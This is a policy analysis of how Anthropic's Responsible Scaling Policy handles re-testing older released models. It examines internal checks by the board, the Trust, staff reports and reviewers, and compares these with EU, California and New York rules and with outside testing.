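The best argument for a calendar trigger is that it works even when nobody can measure *g*, which is why Anthropic used one in 2024. It also doesn't depend on someone recognising that a new technique matters, and a company can't easily dispute whether the date has passed.

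The main weakness of a fixed testing schedule is that progress is uneven. Suppose the entire six-month gain of 1.77x comes from one scaffold, published on a random day. With tests every six months, the next round would begin three months later on average, and almost six months later at worst. Testing every three months would halve both delays. A rule that required a test whenever a technique produced a large gain elsewhere could respond faster, but someone would have to decide what counts as large.

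Setting a date for reassessment also doesn't ensure a good test. Running GPT-5.6 Sol again with the same ARC-AGI-3 harness would probably have produced another low score, however much time had passed. A re-test is useful only if the evaluators first look for better methods, which takes skilled people away from other work. This supports Anthropic's stated reason for moving to a six-month interval, that frequent rounds had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

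Computing cost is a weaker objection. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 per setting, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size. Trials with human participants and expert reviewers are much slower and more expensive, so it makes sense to repeat them less often than automated tests.

Developers could also avoid some re-tests. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score across a range of computing budgets instead of at a single one. If Anthropic had such a curve from a model's release, an analyst could later use it to see what cheaper computation makes possible without running the model again. A new scaffold or tool would still require a new test, because the curve would not show its effect.

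A fixed date works best as an outer limit. A developer could test sooner if a model was close to a threshold or a much better technique appeared, but would still run the full round at six months. If capability grows 10 per cent a month and testing takes a month, a model would need a new round after about three months if the threshold is 1.5 times its current level, and could wait more than a year if the threshold is four times that level. These dates could be wrong if the estimates behind them are, which is the reason for keeping the outer limit.

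## Who can check whether reassessment took place?

Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on time. Usually only people inside the company can tell whether it has retested an older model, and since February 2026 the policy has set no deadline for retesting. Outside reviewers depend on what Anthropic shows them, and it has not promised to publish most of their findings.

### What the board and the Trust would notice

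Under version 2.2, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the Capability Reports from comprehensive assessments. If an assessment never happened, they received no report, and a director would have noticed only by keeping or requesting a list of models and dates.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is best placed to keep that list, since the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy. But the officer also interprets the policy. An officer who applied one six-month period to the whole company could have concluded in August 2025 that no re-test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due. The officer keeps this power in version 3.4, but the governance section no longer includes Anthropic's aim of clarifying ambiguous wording.

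The Trust is probably the strongest check within Anthropic's structure. Its members have no financial interest in the company, and it can elect board members, eventually a majority. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly on matters related to Risk Reports, including capability evaluations. A trustee could ask when Anthropic last tested each model on sale, and the Trust could then request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. However, the briefings don't have to include test dates, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish what it tells the Trust.

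Staff also comment on each Risk Report, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. An employee could point out that an older model's score was measured before a much better scaffold existed. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can approve the report anyway, and then to the board and the Trust. The directors may therefore know that a result is out of date when public readers do not.

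The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on comparing its own risks with those that other companies' models already create. For an old model with lighter safeguards, for example, Anthropic might argue that the model adds little risk because competitors sell something similar. If that argument played a major role in the decision, the two executives could not approve the report alone.

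### What staff can report

Under version 3.4, staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, record its findings, and update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the officer, or could go to the board if they concerned the officer's own conduct. The officer told the board about substantial cases and general trends.

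Suppose an employee had complained in September 2025 that nobody had reassessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet since February. The officer could have replied that the assessment of Opus 4 had restarted the reassessment period, and the board might never have heard about the complaint. Under the current rules, the board would hear about it in the next quarterly update, even if the officer rejected it. But the same complaint would no longer describe a breach, because version 3.4 sets no date for testing. The employee could allege a breach if a Risk Report was late or omitted a public model, but not if it accurately described an old test result.

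Other channels suit that concern better. On its transparency hub, Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents and a forum where employees can suggest safety improvements. In March 2026 it also posted a revised policy on noncompliance reports that added a way to ask informal questions about possible violations. An employee who isn't sure whether an old result is a problem can ask there without accusing anyone.

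For most of the time that the six-month clause was in force, outsiders could not read the rules for these reports. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which the institute used to grade AI companies on safety, Anthropic answered under the option for a policy that was not public and said it expected to share more soon. It had published the policy by 18 December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), about two months before the six-month clause ended.

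Anthropic's commitment to inform the public about possible noncompliance has weakened. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to periodically publish information on internal reports of possible noncompliance and on other difficulties in carrying out the policy. In version 3.4, it says only that it "may provide public notice" if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The October 2024 self-review is the only list of compliance failures on Anthropic's policy updates page as of May 2026, although the company may have disclosed others elsewhere.

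| Check | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Must Anthropic publish the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports of possible breaches | Anonymous, to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anonymous or named, with a choice of recipient | Periodic information under 2.2; optional under 3.4 |
| Updates to the board | Substantial cases and trends | All reports, every quarter | No |
| Information for the Trust | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Risk Reports only, with redactions |
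| Third-party review of compliance | About once a year | About once a year | No |
| External review of Risk Reports | Did not exist | Under certain conditions, or at the Trust's request | Yes, unless the Trust requests a private review |

Anthropic's employees may also speak publicly. In both versions, the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. The promise protects a former employee who says Anthropic re-tests too little, but it doesn't by itself allow anyone to publish confidential test records.

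### The yearly review of compliance

Since the October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. It noted that nobody had done such a review for an RSP before and that it expected to revise the list of commitments the reviewers would check. Version 3.4 keeps the yearly review and still limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

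If the count starts in October 2024, the first review was due around October 2025 and the second around October 2026. Anthropic's updates page, up to its entry of 26 May 2026, does not mention a completed review or name a reviewer, so readers of the page can't tell whether a reviewer has ever looked at the evaluation intervals. This is weak evidence that no review took place, because Anthropic never promised to publish the results.

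An interval is well suited to procedural review because checking it requires dates and very little scientific judgment. A reviewer under version 2.2 would have needed to know which models were on sale, when Anthropic had last assessed each one, and when it had checked whether a new assessment was due. The reviewer would also have needed to know whether Anthropic counted the six months separately for each model or once for the whole company. Publishing which method Anthropic used would have settled the largest ambiguity in the clause, even if the reviewer had found no breach.

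A yearly review is slow compared with a six-month deadline. If the first review had covered the period up to July 2025, it would not have covered an assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was due in August. The next review would have come in mid-2026, after Anthropic had retired the model and replaced the rule. Finding a missed assessment then might have improved later practice, but it would have been too late to prompt a new test while customers were using the model.

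Under version 3.4, a procedural reviewer can check a Risk Report's publication date, coverage date and list of models, though a careful reader could check most of this alone. The reviewer could add more by examining how Anthropic decided which internal models to include, since outsiders don't know what those models are. The review doesn't cover whether a nine-month-old test still supports a low risk rating, because that is a substantive question.

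The procedural review also gives outsiders no control over the decisions themselves. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained in 2024 that the procedure for important decisions was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and said that a more ambitious policy would include strong third-party auditing. The complaint applies especially to re-testing, because the people who would have to act on a bad result also decide whether to re-test.

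### External reviews of Risk Reports

Anthropic can also send a Risk Report to outside experts, who examine its substance. On its transparency hub, Anthropic describes the reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", but the policy requires review only when two conditions are met. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition.

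Williams and Freund criticised this rule as too narrow in March 2026 and wrote that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". Anthropic defended the rule on the grounds that no well-established organisations did this kind of work. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations, for example by committing to work with them. A month later, in version 3.2, Anthropic let the Trust request a review and approve the reviewers. This answers part of the criticism because a review no longer depends on a finding about a model's capabilities, but the Trust still has to request the review.

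The condition about highly capable models may soon matter more. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, but it was describing its overall progress, and the rule on external review depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next Risk Report does not cover a highly capable model.

That argument would fit the wording but not the purpose, since the threshold is meant to identify when mistakes in a risk assessment become most dangerous. Anthropic also lists external review for this threshold in the policy's table of planned safeguards, without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule probably takes priority.

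Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's outside review of the August 2026 section on misalignment is public. It would not on its own complete the policy's full process, which requires at least one reviewer to see each section. It also doesn't cover the sections on weapons, where the case for re-testing an older model with lighter safeguards is strongest.

A full review would give readers a much better chance of learning when a finding rests on old evidence. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and comment on whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and where they disagree. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic can't restrict what they publish, except for confidential information. A reviewer could therefore write that the finding on an older model rests on tests run before the model's release,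 and recommend new ones.

The policy gives reviewers access to the report but not to the models. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which leaves little time to run their own tests even if it gives them access to the models. It may send them the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the Trust, so their review can arrive after the directors have finished with the report.

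Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers by expertise. This makes sense for a document that covers both biology and computer security, but the reviewers could miss a gap in the evidence about an older model. One might read a few paragraphs on that model's knowledge of weapons and another a few on its behaviour, and neither would see that Anthropic had run no new tests in either field.

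### What European and American rules require

Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. It covers harmful manipulation and the cyber, radiological and nuclear risks that Anthropic dropped from the RSP. A legal duty to reassess a model could therefore cover risks that a Risk Report may leave out.

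The closest outside equivalent to the old six-month clause is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic said in July 2025 it would sign. Under the code's safety and security chapter, published that month, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The company must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. There are exceptions, including when the model's abilities and tools have not changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month.

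The update must follow from a full assessment of the model's risks, which includes model evaluations. This comes closer to requiring new tests than version 3 of the RSP does, though a company might argue that some earlier results remain valid. But the six-month rule covers only the most capable models, so an older model can lose its fixed deadline as soon as stronger ones replace it, much as it could under Anthropic's May 2024 wording.

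Another rule in the code suits older models better. It requires a company to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. New tools, more computation for each answer and better evaluation methods can all provide such grounds. In the hypothetical ten-step job, the July scaffold would be a good reason to revisit the January result. But because the rule sets no date, someone at the company has to recognise that the scaffold matters. The reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries, so outsiders can't easily confirm that an update took place.

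SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Because this duty is to report assessments, it doesn't clearly require new tests, and it doesn't cover customers' use of an older public model. The summaries are not public.

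California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, review them at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A customer building a better scaffold wouldn't trigger such a report. But the law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. If Anthropic included a testing interval in its compliance framework, failing to meet it could have legal consequences that missing a deadline in the voluntary RSP never had.

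Anthropic's transparency hub makes it harder to tell whether such an interval exists. Its list of techniques that the company "may" use, last updated in July 2026, includes "systematic evaluations at defined intervals" to detect signs of increased catastrophic risk. The phrase could refer to the compliance framework or to an internal schedule, or it could be left over from the earlier RSP. Anthropic could state the length of the interval, and whether it covers released models, in one more sentence.

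New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it in December 2025, the main duties announced were to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident report could prompt a company to retest a released model, but only after something has gone wrong. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. If auditors check a company against its own framework, the audits will help with reassessment only where the framework clearly commits the company to testing. An audit of the current RSP would face the same difficulty as the yearly compliance review.

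### Testing a released model from outside

Outsiders can test a released model themselves instead of relying entirely on Anthropic's records. A researcher with a new scaffold can buy access to an older Claude model and repeat a public coding or hacking test. The result wouldn't show whether Anthropic had done the same, but it could show that a published score was out of date. This works less well for biological weapons, where refusals and classifiers may hide the model's capabilities, and it becomes much harder once Anthropic retires the model.

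Outside organisations with special access could check more. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the independent groups that have tested its models. Public scrutiny of this work has focused on testing before release. The Future of Life Institute asked companies six questions about external testing, including how much access evaluators had and for how long, all in a section on testing before deployment. Asking when an outside group last tested each model still on sale would give companies a reason to keep that information ready.

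In September 2026 Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, as ANI reported that month. Dario Amodei proposed the practice for AI companies in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. Embedded evaluators could give outsiders a more permanent view, since they could look at test logs directly without waiting for a Risk Report or a yearly review.

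How much this helps with older models depends on what the evaluators are allowed to examine. The essay is about the pace of frontier development, so Anthropic could plausibly meet the commitment with evaluators who see only models in training or awaiting release. To check reassessment, the evaluators would also need the dates and methods of past tests, access to released models without their usual safeguards, and permission to publish what they find. With that access, they could repeat an old test with current tools, which neither the procedural reviewers nor the readers of a Risk Report can do.
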